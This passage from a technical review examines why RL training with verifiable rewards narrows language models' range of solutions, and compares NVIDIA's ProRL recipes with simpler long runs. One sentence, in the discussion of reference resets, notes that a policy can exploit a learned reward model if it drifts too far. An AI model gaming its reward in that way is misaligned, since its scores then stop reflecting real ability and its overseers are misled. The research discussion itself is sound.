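If the advantage is an option's reward minus the model's average reward $\bar{r}$, the formula simplifies to $\eta\,\pi(v)(r(v)-\bar{r})$. (With small groups of rollouts the expected update is somewhat smaller, but the signs stay the same.) Take three options with average rewards of 0.6, 0 and 1, and set $\eta$ to 1:

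| Option | Average reward | Early probability | Early update | Late probability | Late update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.6 | 0.45 | +0.144 | 0.98 | −0.008 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.54 | −0.151 | 0 | 0 |
| Best | 1 | 0.01 | +0.007 | 0.02 | +0.008 |

Early on, the average reward is 0.28, and the good option scores well above it. One update raises the good option's probability from 45% to about 52%, but the best option's only from 1.00% to 1.01%. Later, once the bad option is gone, the average reward is 0.608. The good option now scores slightly below average, and the best option begins to displace it. In this example, the good option falls below average once the best option is more than one and a half times as likely as the bad one.

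Yao and colleagues call the early stage of training exploitation and the later stage exploration. They found the same pattern in simulations with three options and groups of two samples. In their view, stopping during exploitation leaves the model with a narrower range of solutions, and continuing into exploration can widen it.

The later stage can be very slow, though. At a learning rate of 0.1, the best option in the example needs about 710 expected updates to grow from 2% to 50%, and about 6,400 if it starts at 0.2%. Steps in this toy example don't correspond to training steps of a language model, but the ratio is still informative. A solution that starts out ten times rarer takes about nine times as long to reach 50%.

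### Two conditions for recovery

The rare option must still appear in the rollouts to be reinforced directly. The expected update averages over many possible groups, but a real run uses only the groups it samples.

The dominant option must also fail sometimes. The checker gives a complete solution either 1 or 0, so an average reward of 0.6 makes most sense for a choice made partway through, such as a method that leads to the right answer 60% of the time. A rarer method can overtake the dominant one if it is more reliable, but nothing favours it if both always succeed. Yao and colleagues justify unequal positive rewards differently, by citing a factor in the training objective that weights sampled answers unequally.

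In fact, the rarer one becomes less likely. Suppose the good option in the example also has a reward of 1. The early updates become +0.243 for the common correct option, −0.248 for the bad one and +0.005 for the rare correct one. By the time the bad option is down to 1%, the rare correct option has fallen from 1% to about 0.2%. After that, almost every rollout succeeds, so the advantages shrink towards zero and training does not bring the rare option back. This does no harm on a problem where the common method always works, but the lost method may have been the only one that would have worked on other problems.

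Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, note that at the optimum of the standard objective with a KL penalty, the probabilities of two equally rewarded solutions keep the same ratio as in the starting model. The narrowing must therefore come from the process of training toward that optimum. They simulated a model choosing among 300 responses, including two groups of correct ones that represented different ways of solving the problem and earned equal rewards. Even when both groups began with equal probability, random sampling made one more likely than the other, generally by a wider margin when there were fewer rollouts per step.

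They then counted how often the weaker way recovered after becoming under-sampled, meaning that it supplied less than one rollout per group on average. It became under-sampled within 1,000 steps in 832 of 900 runs (92.4%), and it climbed back above the threshold within the next 200 updates in only 2.6% of those 832. The runs included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 or 0.05, at least a hundred times the one in *Scaling Up RL*. But 200 updates is a short window for testing a theory about prolonged training, and neither way was better than the other, so the simulation does not rule out the recovery that Yao and colleagues describe. It does show that a valid solution can easily drop out of the rollouts before a long run could use it.

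*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* provides evidence from a real model. Its task is Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target, so a program can list every valid solution. Pass@256 rose from 22.8% in the starting model to 59.6% at step 50, then fell to 38.5% by step 275. The range widened first and then narrowed, which is the reverse of the order in the two-stage theory. Some of the early rise probably came from the model learning the answer format, since fewer than 3% of the starting model's outputs were in a valid format.

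In the same experiment, the narrowing occurred at the start of the solution. Some valid first moves had become rare by step 275, and the model completed solutions beginning with them in only 1.8% of attempts. When the researchers supplied the first number and operation, it completed 21.2%, compared with 11.3% with the same help at step 50. The model had therefore become better at finishing these solutions, even though it now rarely began them on its own. Mixing some of the step-50 weights back into the final model's later layers increased the share of valid solutions it found by 37%, without reducing its success rate on the first try. This shows that the lost solutions were still recoverable, although ordinary training up to step 275 was not bringing them back.

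### Training only on mistakes

Late in the toy example, the dominant option's failures lower its probability, which leaves more for the best option. Yao and colleagues therefore tested whether updating a model only on below-average rollouts could keep its range of solutions wide for longer.

The idea came from Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, once using only the correct rollouts and once using only the incorrect ones. Trained on correct rollouts, the 7B model became more accurate on its first try but did worse than the starting model when both had more than 8 attempts per problem. Trained on incorrect rollouts, it improved at small numbers of attempts and matched or beat the starting model at 256. Its entropy also stayed close to the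 starting model's, while training on correct rollouts made entropy drop quickly.

The update rule explains the difference. Suppose a wrong token has a probability of 0.6 and two alternatives have 0.3 and 0.1. If the model samples the wrong token and updates with an advantage of −1 and a learning rate of 1, the probabilities become about 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12. Most of the freed probability goes to the alternative that was already more likely. A token with a probability of one in a million would rise to only 1.09 in a million. (NVIDIA's BroRL method also builds on an analysis of how answers outside the sample gain or lose probability.) Zhu and colleagues therefore conclude that negative updates refine what the model already knows and do not introduce entirely new behaviour. That supports using them to preserve coverage, but they are unlikely to produce solutions that the starting model almost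 never writes.

Yao and colleagues applied negative-only updates to GRPO and measured pass@256:

| Starting model and benchmark | Starting model (%) | GRPO (%) | GRPO, negative updates only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AMC 2023 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 66.7 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 88.0 | 72.6 | 72.2 |
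| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, AMC 2023 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 92.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 50.0 | 40.0 | 46.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, AIME 2025 | 36.7 | 16.7 | 26.7 |

The largest gain was six problems, on AIME 2025. The loss on MATH-500 was 79 problems, and the negative-only version did no better there than ordinary GRPO. With Llama, negative-only training lost less than GRPO on all three competitions but never got back to the starting model's level.

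These experiments test a remedy suggested by the theory more than the theory itself. The theory's distinctive prediction is that a rare solution first stagnates and then overtakes a common one during ordinary training. Testing this would require tracking the probabilities of particular solutions through a long run, or at least measuring coverage at many checkpoints. Yao and colleagues instead compared the coverage of trained models. They also tracked token entropy on MATH during training, and it fell and then rose in three of their four Qwen runs. One of these was an ordinary run with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that clips updates by whole solution instead of by token. This resembles the predicted reversal, but the GSPO model still solved only 72.8% of MATH-500 in 256 attempts, about 15 points below the starting model. As in NVIDIA's model, token entropy was a poor guide to the variety of answers.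 On AMC 2023, negative-only GRPO kept token entropy slightly above the starting model's (0.124 against 0.118), while answer entropy fell from 2.56 to 1.74, nearly as low as the 1.67 under ordinary GRPO.

The benefit of negative updates also depends on the model. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that negative updates only matched DAPO at 32 attempts on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), training on mistakes alone worked when the model was already strong at the task, but training on successes alone worked better when it was weak. This fits the arithmetic above, because taking probability away from a wrong answer helps only if a good alternative is reasonably likely to receive it.

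### Updates that can no longer extend coverage

The overtraining account begins with how quickly pass@k saturates. Suppose a model solves a training problem in 1 of 8 rollouts. If its true success rate is 1/8, its pass@256 on that problem is

$$1 - (7/8)^{256} \approx 1 - 1.4 \times 10^{-15}.$$

For practical purposes this is already 1. The true rate could be well below 1/8, since a single success may be lucky. But even if every success rate was equally likely beforehand, the expected pass@256 after one success in eight is about 99.9%. Further training on the problem can make the model more reliable, but it can hardly increase coverage, and it can still concentrate probability on the solutions the model already prefers. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* calls such updates overtraining with respect to pass@256, and finds that they make up most of the training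 even in the first pass through the data.

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 epochs. That took 140 steps of 8,192 rollouts each, about as many rollouts as 280 of NVIDIA's steps. After epoch 5, the success rate on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, but first-try accuracy on MATH-500 stayed at about 72%. Averaged over Minerva and OlympiadBench, pass@1 rose from about 26% in the starting model to 37.3% at epoch 5 and 37.7% at epoch 20, while pass@256 fell from about 80% to 75.2% and then to 70.6%. Nearly all of the first-try gain therefore came in the first five epochs, but about half of the loss in coverage came in the fifteen after that.

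The model learned to solve new problems, but it later lost most of them. The starting model failed all 256 attempts on 265 of 976 problems from AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench. By epoch 2, the trained model had solved 70 of those 265 at least once. Across all six checkpoints it solved 134 of them, but at epoch 20 it could solve only 38. By then it could also no longer solve 152 of the 711 problems that the starting model could, a net loss of 114.

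Sampling noise could explain many of these changes. If a problem's success rate has not changed and two equal batches of attempts contain five successes between them, the chance that all five fall in the later batch is about 3%. Stricter thresholds give these counts at epoch 20:

| Correct answers in the evaluation where the problem was solved | Problems gained | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 38 | 152 |
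| At least 2 | 17 | 91 |
| At least 5 | 3 | 32 |

Only three gains were well supported at the end of this run. The losses are much harder to attribute to chance.

To find out which updates did the damage, the researchers trained separate models on problems with 0, 1, 4 or 8 correct rollouts out of 8. Only the model trained on problems with no correct rollouts improved on the starting model's pass@256 on both of the harder benchmarks. Those trained on problems with more successes tended to lose progressively more. Under GRPO a group of failures gives no signal, so these runs used a different rule that penalises every wrong answer, even when the whole group is wrong. (Giving partial credit is another way to get a signal from such problems.)

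The account predicts this result, but so do the findings of Zhu and colleagues. A group with no correct rollouts produces only negative updates, and a group with eight produces only positive ones. The experiment therefore changed the kind of update along with the difficulty of the problems, so it can't show which of the two protected coverage. Some problems in the zero-success group were also still within the model's reach. If the model has a 99% chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts, it still has about an 87% chance of failing eight times in a row. Some of the improvement may thus have come from making rare solutions more common, which would preserve coverage rather than extend it.

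The researchers also built a training method on this idea, Bayesian Boundary Gating, which gives most weight to problems with no observed success and ignores those solved in at least four of eight attempts. Its pass@256 matched the starting model's 78.5% on OlympiadBench and was 81.1% on Minerva, compared with the starting model's 80.9%. On AIME 2025, its pass@256 was 10 points higher than the starting model's, a gain of three problems. Its first-try accuracy on OlympiadBench was 37.1%, compared with 39.6% for GRPO. The method largely stopped the losses in coverage, but there was little sign that it widened coverage outside one small benchmark. All these figures come from single runs with 7-billion-parameter models.

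Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, proposes the opposite treatment for hard problems. Zhou argues that when the model rarely solves a problem, most groups contain no correct rollout. Meanwhile, updates on other problems change the shared weights, so the model may lose the rare solution before training reinforces it. Zhou's method uses ordinary GRPO for problems that the starting model solves at least once in eight attempts. On the rest, it only penalises movement away from the starting model. Over three runs of 1,000 steps on Omni-MATH, pass@256 averaged 73.0%, compared with 68.3% for GRPO and 69.1% for the starting model.

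If this is right, training on problems the model can already solve does little harm as long as something protects the rare solutions to other problems. But there is reason to doubt the numbers. Zhou's GRPO averages after 1,000 steps (25.1% at one attempt and 68.3% at 256) are identical to those Yue and colleagues published for step 150 of their own run, as is the 97.2% on MATH500. The counts of lost problems are also inconsistent, since GRPO loses about 654 rarely solved problems in one table but only about 201 problems of all kinds in another. The argument about missing evidence doesn't depend on these results, but they shouldn't be used to choose between the two treatments.

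### What the two explanations predict for a longer run

Under the two-stage theory, coverage can recover with longer training. Once the common solutions have become as likely as they can, they still sometimes fail, and those failures allow better, rarer solutions to become more likely. Under the overtraining account, longer training makes coverage worse unless the choice of problems changes, because the model reliably solves more and more of its training problems and fewer updates can add anything.

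The checkpoints so far fit the overtraining account better. Coverage fell in the runs by Yue and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, and it kept falling through all 20 epochs here. On Countdown, it rose and then fell. But none of these runs was as long as NVIDIA's, so coverage might still recover with longer training. Yao and colleagues note that their theory is consistent with the ProRL team's complaint about early stopping, but they developed the theory to explain that claim, so the match is not independent evidence for either.

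The explanations also overlap. During the 20-epoch run, the share of training problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight rollouts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. The usual solution almost never fails on those problems, so they lack one of the conditions for a second stage. Longer training on the same problems therefore leaves fewer of the failures that recovery depends on. New or harder problems would produce more failures, and they are also the remedy under the overtraining account.

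*DAPO*'s filter is only a partial fix, since it keeps a problem that the model solves in 15 of 16 rollouts. Ordinary GRPO also gets no training signal from fully solved groups, yet its pass@256 still fell in the overtraining experiments, by 3.2 points on MATH-500.

Neither explanation helps much in understanding how narrowing spreads from one problem to another. Yao and colleagues analyse one choice at a time, and Li and colleagues simulate responses that share no weights. Yet the 152 lost problems came from benchmarks outside the training data, so the narrowing must have spread from the problems the model trained on. Whether a longer run reverses or worsens this loss may therefore depend on how varied its problems are as well as how hard they are.

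If coverage recovered during one of NVIDIA's runs, that would not by itself show that longer training was the cause, because those runs also used a broader set of problems. A recovery while the problems stayed the same would support the two-stage theory, but if coverage recovered only after harder or more varied problems were added, the overtraining account would explain it better.

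## How training runs are kept going for thousands of steps

An ordinary GRPO run usually stalls or breaks down well before it reaches thousands of steps. To train for longer, NVIDIA had to change the recipe, and it made further changes during training. That makes it hard to tell how much of the result came from the extra steps rather than from the other changes.

### What stops an ordinary run

The best-known cause is entropy collapse, which *What Broke & Why* describes as a feedback loop. Training makes successful answers more likely, so the model tries fewer alternatives. It then finds fewer new successes, and training reinforces an even narrower set. In *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trained a model to write database queries, entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps when there was no KL penalty, and accuracy then levelled off. *STARE* (2026) reports a slower collapse, in which a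 model trained using GRPO with *DAPO*'s filter lost nearly all its entropy during the first 1,000 steps of a 5,000-step experiment.

A run can also fail suddenly. When NVIDIA simply extended its first run, the model's validation score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. At other times, scores stopped improving while the model's divergence from the reference copy jumped.

According to *Scaling Up RL*, the KL penalty can increasingly dominate the objective as training goes on, so that the model learns less and less from the rewards. One possible reason is the formula for the penalty on each token, $x - \log x - 1$, where $x$ is the reference probability divided by the current one. If the model samples a token that training has made 10,000 times less likely than it was under the reference, the penalty is about 1, as large as a typical advantage, even with NVIDIA's tiny coefficient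 of 0.0001. For a token that has become 10,000 times more likely, the penalty is only about 0.0008.

Some models also start repeating themselves until they hit the token limit, so the checker never receives a proper final answer. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that training typically became unstable once the limit cut off 10–15% of rollouts, and that it did not recover without intervention.

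A less visible cause of collapse is a numerical mismatch between the two programs most systems use, one to generate rollouts and another to update the weights. They compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared ways of correcting for this on a 104-billion-parameter model. Training with the standard method collapsed within about 800 steps. With a partial correction, it held until about step 2,700 and then failed too, so a run that has been stable for 2,000 steps may still collapse.

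### NVIDIA's remedies

*Scaling Up RL*, which came out in July 2025, combines several remedies, some of them borrowed from *DAPO*.

One way to keep a run going is to set separate upper and lower clipping bounds. With the usual limit of 20% in both directions, a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise all the way to 1, but a token at 0.001 gains nothing from further increases in that step once it reaches 0.0012. The rule therefore holds back rare tokens the most. NVIDIA kept the lower bound at 20% and raised the upper one to 40%. If every step raised the rare token exactly to its limit, it would reach a probability of 0.5 in 19 steps instead of 35. In NVIDIA's tests, the higher upper bound slowed entropy collapse and gave the best validation scores. A lower bound of 10% also kept entropy up, because it limits how far each step can reduce the probability of tokens in failed answers, but the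 model learned less.

*DAPO*'s dynamic sampling drops groups whose rollouts all succeed or all fail, and the model improved faster than when it trained on every group. But the filter wastes more compute as training goes on. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued NVIDIA's training from step 3,000, and only 41% of the rollouts passed the filter.

NVIDIA also sampled its rollouts at a temperature of 1.2. If a model gives two options probabilities of 90% and 10%, it picks the less likely one about 14% of the time at this temperature, but only 2.5% of the time at 0.6. In the first run, training at 0.6 became unstable early, and both the average reward and the AIME 2024 score fell. At 1.2, rewards started lower but eventually passed those at 0.6. The higher temperature still worked better in the seventh run, when the model was already strong. Raising the temperature alone delayed entropy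 collapse but did not prevent it.

To test the KL penalty, NVIDIA compared plain GRPO with three alternatives: a penalty with a coefficient of 0.0001, the higher upper clipping bound, and a bonus that switches on when entropy falls below a target. All three slowed the collapse in entropy. NVIDIA combined the penalty with the higher bound and left out the bonus because it added another sensitive setting to tune. *DAPO* had dropped the penalty, which NVIDIA argued makes sense for a model that has only been pretrained. NVIDIA kept it because its own starting model could already reason coherently and was worth staying close to.

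Resetting the reference model returns the penalty to about zero, which keeps it from holding back further learning. In what NVIDIA calls a hard reset, the trainer also clears the optimizer's running averages of past gradients, which determine the size of the next updates. After the Codeforces drop, a hard reset restored stability and the scores began to improve again. Because the reset changed both the reference model and the optimizer, we can't tell from this test which change mattered.

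All these tests tracked rewards, entropy and validation scores, but none measured coverage. They therefore provide evidence about how to keep a run improving, but little about how to keep its range of solutions wide.

### The data and the eight runs

The training set had about 136,000 tasks: 40,000 in mathematics, 37,000 logic puzzles, 25,000 in science, 24,000 in programming and 10,000 that test whether a model follows instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. The puzzles came from Reasoning Gym, a program that generates about 100 types of problems, and NVIDIA used 96 of them. For science, NVIDIA kept only problems where DeepSeek-R1's answer agreed with the published one. Mathematics and science answers earned either full reward or none, while answers in the other domains could earn partial credit.

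Training took about 16,000 GPU hours on 32 H100 chips, or roughly three weeks of continuous running. NVIDIA divided it into eight successive runs and decided when to intervene by watching the validation scores:

| Run | What NVIDIA changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Began with four domains, without instruction following, and a limit of about 8,000 tokens | Answers shortened, then lengthened as scores rose; towards the end, training became unstable and scores fell |
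| 2 | Hard reset, same settings | Scores improved again while answer length stayed about the same |
| 3 | Added the instruction-following tasks | Answers suddenly grew longer because the model repeated itself and failed to stop |
| 4 and 5 | Penalised answers that did not end properly | Answers became somewhat shorter; gains eventually levelled off |
| 6 and 7 | Raised rollouts per problem from 16 to 32, with two hard resets | Scores and answer length rose again |
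| 8 | Raised the limit to 16,000 tokens and returned to 16 rollouts | Small gains on hard mathematics, larger ones in other domains |

The validation set included parts of the benchmarks that NVIDIA later used to evaluate the model, among them AIME 2024, Codeforces and GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions). Because the team used the validation scores to decide when to intervene, the final results on those benchmarks probably overstate the model's ability somewhat.

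The table also shows that NVIDIA changed other settings whenever it extended training. When progress stalled after run 5, NVIDIA doubled the number of rollouts and reset the reference. The improvement that followed could have come from either change, the additional training, or some combination.

### What ProRL v2 changed

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) announced ProRL v2 in August 2025. It extended the model's training from about 2,000 steps to 3,000, and the recipe again changed at the same time.

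The new version still subtracts the group's mean reward when calculating advantages, but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's own. Under GRPO, a lone success among 16 rollouts gets 3.87 times the advantage of a success in an evenly split group. The new rule reduces that ratio to 1.875. NVIDIA also lowered the upper clipping bound from 0.4 to 0.28. Both changes reduce the extra reinforcement that rare successes receive, which is a little surprising in a recipe meant to find new solutions, though the changes may have been worthwhile for stability.

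ProRL v2 reduced the KL penalty on extreme tokens by changing the formula to $\frac{1}{2}(\log x)^2$ and limiting the logarithm to between −10 and 10. For the token that had become 10,000 times less likely, this gives about 42 before multiplication by the coefficient, compared with about 9,990 under the earlier formula. Resets came every 200 to 500 steps, or sooner if the divergence spiked or validation scores stalled. These resets no longer cleared the optimizer's memory. Training still continued successfully, so clearing it was probably not essential.

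To keep answers short, NVIDIA returned to a limit of 8,000 tokens and added a length penalty that follows a cosine curve and favors the shortest answers. NVIDIA applied the penalty only part of the time, for example on for 100 updates and then off for 500, so that the model did not get stuck writing short answers. ProRL v2 also corrects for the mismatch between the program that generates rollouts and the one that updates the weights, as Liu and colleagues describe.

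### Long runs with simpler recipes

*JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that a long run doesn't need all this. It started from the same distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model as NVIDIA and trained it for 4,380 steps with fixed settings and no KL penalty, resets, dynamic sampling or length penalty. The only special measure was an upper clipping bound of 0.28. Entropy moved between about 1.0 and 1.6 without a lasting decline. Average first-try accuracy on nine mathematics benchmarks reached 54.9%, slightly above the 53.1% of ProRL v2, which had also trained on four other domains. The same settings then worked for 3,440 steps on a second model of the same size.

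He and colleagues also tried adding two common refinements. A penalty on very long answers pushed entropy down to 0.5–0.6, and accuracy on AIME 2024 levelled off at 50%, compared with 55% for the simple recipe. Adding a more lenient answer checker as well lowered accuracy to 45%. A remedy for a problem in one recipe may therefore cause that problem in another. *ProRL v2*'s length penalty may have been useful with its other settings, but not every recipe needs one.

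Khatri and colleagues went further, training an 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 steps and 100,000 GPU hours without a KL penalty. Their recipe, ScaleRL, has several other safeguards. It interrupts overlong reasoning and prompts the model for an answer, which kept cut-off rollouts below 5% for most of the run. It calculates the final token probabilities at higher numerical precision, and it permanently drops any problem that the model solves in at least 90% of attempts, which fits the overtraining account. Entropy fell throughout their experiments while performance kept improving, so falling entropy doesn't always mean that a run is about to fail. Runs with small and large batches had nearly identical entropy curves, but the large batches gave much better results.

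Resets predate ProRL. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes replacing the reference copy every 400 steps during the 10,400-step training of R1-Zero, the version of DeepSeek's model that learned to reason without worked examples. Tang and colleagues used the same interval for a trillion-parameter model, with NVIDIA's coefficient of 0.0001, and later dropped the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) provides some direct evidence that resets help. It compared them with a fixed KL penalty and with one that weakened over time. In theory, the weakening penalty should lead to the same final model as the resets, but the resets worked better. But the rewards in that experiment came from a learned model of human preferences, which a language model can exploit if it drifts too far. Automatic checks of mathematical answers are harder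 to fool, so the advantage may not carry over to training that uses them.

Long runs therefore don't need resets. Resets mainly solve a problem that the KL penalty creates, and a run without a penalty has no reference copy to reset. Whether the penalty is worth using depends on the setup. Tang and colleagues' 104-billion-parameter model collapsed without it, and in *ReToolSQL* a small penalty that ended after 80 steps was enough to prevent the early loss of entropy. He and colleagues did not try adding resets to their recipe, so doing so might still have improved it.

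### How to measure the length of a run

R1-Zero's step count is five times NVIDIA's, but the model did not make five times as many attempts, because a step means something different in each paper. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a step is one update of the weights, using 512 rollouts. Each round of sampling produced 8,192 rollouts, enough for 16 steps. NVIDIA counts a whole round of sampling as one step, although it updates the weights four times in each round. By NVIDIA's way of counting, R1-Zero trained for 650 steps.

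| Training run | Published steps | Rounds of sampling | Rollouts used in training | Weight updates | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, main run | 450 | 450 | 0.46 million | – | – |
| *Scaling Up RL* | about 2,000 | about 2,000 | at least 8.2 million | about 8,000 | 16,000 (H100) |
| *JustRL*, first model | 4,380 | 4,380 | 9.0 million | about 17,500 | 11,500 (A800) |
| R1-Zero | 10,400 | 650 | 5.3 million | 10,400 | 100,000 (H800) |

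R1-Zero has the most steps in the table but fewer rollouts than either of the other long runs. *JustRL* has more than twice as many steps as NVIDIA's first recipe but only slightly more rollouts.

Published step counts don't always agree, even for the same model. *Scaling Up RL* mentions "hundreds of thousands of steps", while NVIDIA's later post gives 2,000 for the same model and He and colleagues list 2,450. The larger figure can't refer to rounds of sampling, because 100,000 rounds would have left about 18 seconds for each one to generate and learn from 4,096 long answers. For ProRL v2, He and colleagues list 256 problems per step and Liu and colleagues list 512. Liu and colleagues' continuation of that run used 4.39 million rollouts over 225 steps, or about 19,500 per step, of which roughly 8,000 remained after filtering. A step of ProRL v2 could therefore mean 4,096, 8,192 or about 19,500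 rollouts, depending on the source and on whether the discarded ones are counted.

The number of rollouts generated is the most useful measure for judging whether earlier runs stopped too soon, because a model can only find a rare solution if it makes enough attempts. The number of weight updates is a useful second measure, since it limits how often training can act on what the model finds. GPU hours are better for comparing costs, but they depend on the hardware and the size of the model. Khatri and colleagues describe their run as having 3.5 times as many steps as ProRL and using about six times as much compute, but they also used newer chips. Token counts would be better still if researchers measured them directly. He and colleagues estimate that they used half as much compute as ProRL v2, but they calculated this by multiplying the number of rollouts by the maximum length and assuming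 that dynamic sampling discards half of the rollouts.

### Why the comparison does not isolate duration

NVIDIA trained its model for much longer, on about 18 times as many rollouts as Yue and colleagues used in their main run. But almost everything else also differed, including the starting models. Yue and colleagues sampled 8 rollouts per problem at a temperature of 1.0, without a KL penalty. NVIDIA sampled 16 or 32 at a temperature of 1.2, and used wider clipping and a KL penalty with resets. The number of rollouts per problem may itself affect coverage, since raising it improved pass@128 even in a short run.

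The difference in data may matter even more. Yue and colleagues had 2,000 training problems, so their model went through the whole set about 29 times in 450 steps. NVIDIA's model made about four passes through its 136,000 tasks in 2,000 steps, or perhaps nine if the filter discarded as many tasks as it did later. If repeated practice on the same problems reduces a model's coverage, as the overtraining account holds, NVIDIA's model could have kept more of its coverage because it saw each problem less often, even though it trained for longer.

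A run like *JustRL*'s would be a much better test of whether more training restores lost coverage. It starts from the same model as NVIDIA's, keeps its settings and data fixed throughout, and goes through its 17,000 mathematics problems about 66 times. If pass@256 fell early in such a run and then recovered, more training would be the only plausible explanation. *JustRL* reports only first-try accuracy, which can't show whether coverage recovered because it also rose in the short runs that lost coverage.

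## What prolonged runs gained and lost, question by question

The most direct evidence about what prolonged training adds comes from NVIDIA's released models, because *JustRL* did not measure coverage. ProRL v1 was trained for about 2,000 steps and ProRL v2 for about 3,000, and both derive from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model. Other researchers can test these models and their starting model on the same questions and compare which questions each can solve.

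### NVIDIA's claims and the first-try gains

NVIDIA wrote in its post on ProRL v2 that the model does well on tasks where the starting model "always failed", and that both pass@1 and pass@k rose over thousands of steps. It did not report how many attempts "always" was based on. Wu and colleagues describe the ProRL team as arguing that reinforcement learning fails to add new solutions only in fields where the starting model was already well trained. If so, the gains should be largest where the starting model was weak.

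The model clearly became more reliable during prolonged training. *Scaling Up RL* reports average gains of 14.7 points in mathematics (15.7 elsewhere in the report), 13.9 in programming, 25.1 in science, 18.1 in instruction following and 54.8 on the logic puzzles from Reasoning Gym. Wu and colleagues measured mathematics separately, with 32 attempts per question on five benchmarks, and found that scores rose from 54.5% to 65.4%.

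But these are all average scores for a single attempt, so they show little about what the starting model could do with more attempts. In a smaller experiment, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 school-level problems that a Qwen mathematics model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The starting model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. NVIDIA's puzzle scores also include partial credit, and the test puzzles came from the same generators as the training puzzles.

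NVIDIA's starting model was already strong for its size. It had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters according to *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). With 8,192 attempts per question, the starting model solves 99.6% of MATH500 and 92.7% of OlympiadBench, so few problems on these benchmarks are left to solve. A solution that first appears during ProRL may also rely on methods the model learned from R1, so it would not show that reinforcement learning alone can produce those methods.

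### Right answers in the wrong format

Some of the 54.8-point gain on puzzles came from learning the answer format rather than from better reasoning. Reasoning Gym's instructions require the final answer to be placed between answer tags, but the starting model consistently used a LaTeX box, the usual convention in mathematics, and scored badly even on simple arithmetic and algebra. *Scaling Up RL* acknowledges this and says the format was relatively easy to learn, but does not estimate how much of the gain came from it.

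A format error can also look like a complete inability to solve a problem. If a model always puts the right answer outside the tags the checker reads, its pass@k is zero however large k is. Training that only taught it to use the tags would then appear to have taught it to solve a problem it couldn't solve before.

NVIDIA's model often made little progress on some of the harder puzzles. *Scaling Up RL* lists such tasks under arc (inferring a rule from examples), code, cognition and games. It attributes the failures to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge, and suggests the model may need to learn from worked examples first. Some of the largest puzzle gains came on easy tasks where the starting model had mainly used the wrong format, so the gains were not always largest where its reasoning was weakest.

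Wu and colleagues tried to remove the format problem before comparing the models. They made the instructions clearer and had the checker look for a boxed answer if it found no tags. They also added corrections for some puzzles, such as removing the spaces from a palindrome or writing out the exponents in a prime factorisation. Most of these corrections helped the starting model, because ProRL had already learned the expected formats. A few may have been too generous. In BoxNet, where the answer is a list in a strict data format, the checker kept the first value if the model gave several. Any lead ProRL still has under these rules is better evidence of a real gain than its original scores.

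### Four possible outcomes

Wu and colleagues first posted their comparison in July 2025 and have since revised it. Several of them also worked on ProRL. They gave the trained model and its starting model the same number of attempts at each question, and sorted the questions into four groups:

- **Kept:** both models solved the question at least once.
- **Gained:** only the trained model solved it.
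- **Lost:** only the starting model solved it.
- **Never solved:** neither model solved it.

For models with up to 7 billion parameters, they allowed 8,192 attempts per question in mathematics and 2,048 on other benchmarks. They halved both numbers for 14-billion-parameter models. Answers could run to 32,768 tokens. The results for ProRL v1, grouped by subject, were:

| Questions | Kept | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
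|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (six benchmarks) | 1,355 | 5 | 56 | 131 |
| University-level science (SciBench) | 616 | 10 | 35 | 31 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench and LiveBench) | 250 | 16 | 37 | 279 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 75 | 3 | 26 | 329 |
| Other LiveBench tasks | 104 | 2 | 9 | 35 |
| Total | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |

ProRL v1 lost more questions than it gained in every group. On AIME 2024, the starting model solved 28 of the 30 problems within 8,192 attempts, while ProRL v1 solved 25. It lost three problems and gained none, even though first-try accuracy on them all had risen from 31% to 46%.

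Most of the gains came outside mathematics, but so did most of the unsolved questions. ProRL v1 gained 10 of the 41 SciBench questions that the starting model had failed, although that model had solved 94% of the benchmark. In programming, where the starting model had solved about half the questions, ProRL gained 16 of the 295 it had failed. On the factual questions, where it had solved less than a quarter, ProRL gained 3 of 332. Among these three groups, ProRL gained the smallest share of unsolved questions where the starting model was weakest. The factual questions are a poor test of reasoning, but leaving them out still gives 33 gains and 137 losses.

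The totals show a net loss on standard benchmarks, but they leave out Reasoning Gym, where NVIDIA reports its largest gains. They therefore don't refute a claim of gains on puzzles.

### Where ProRL kept its lead

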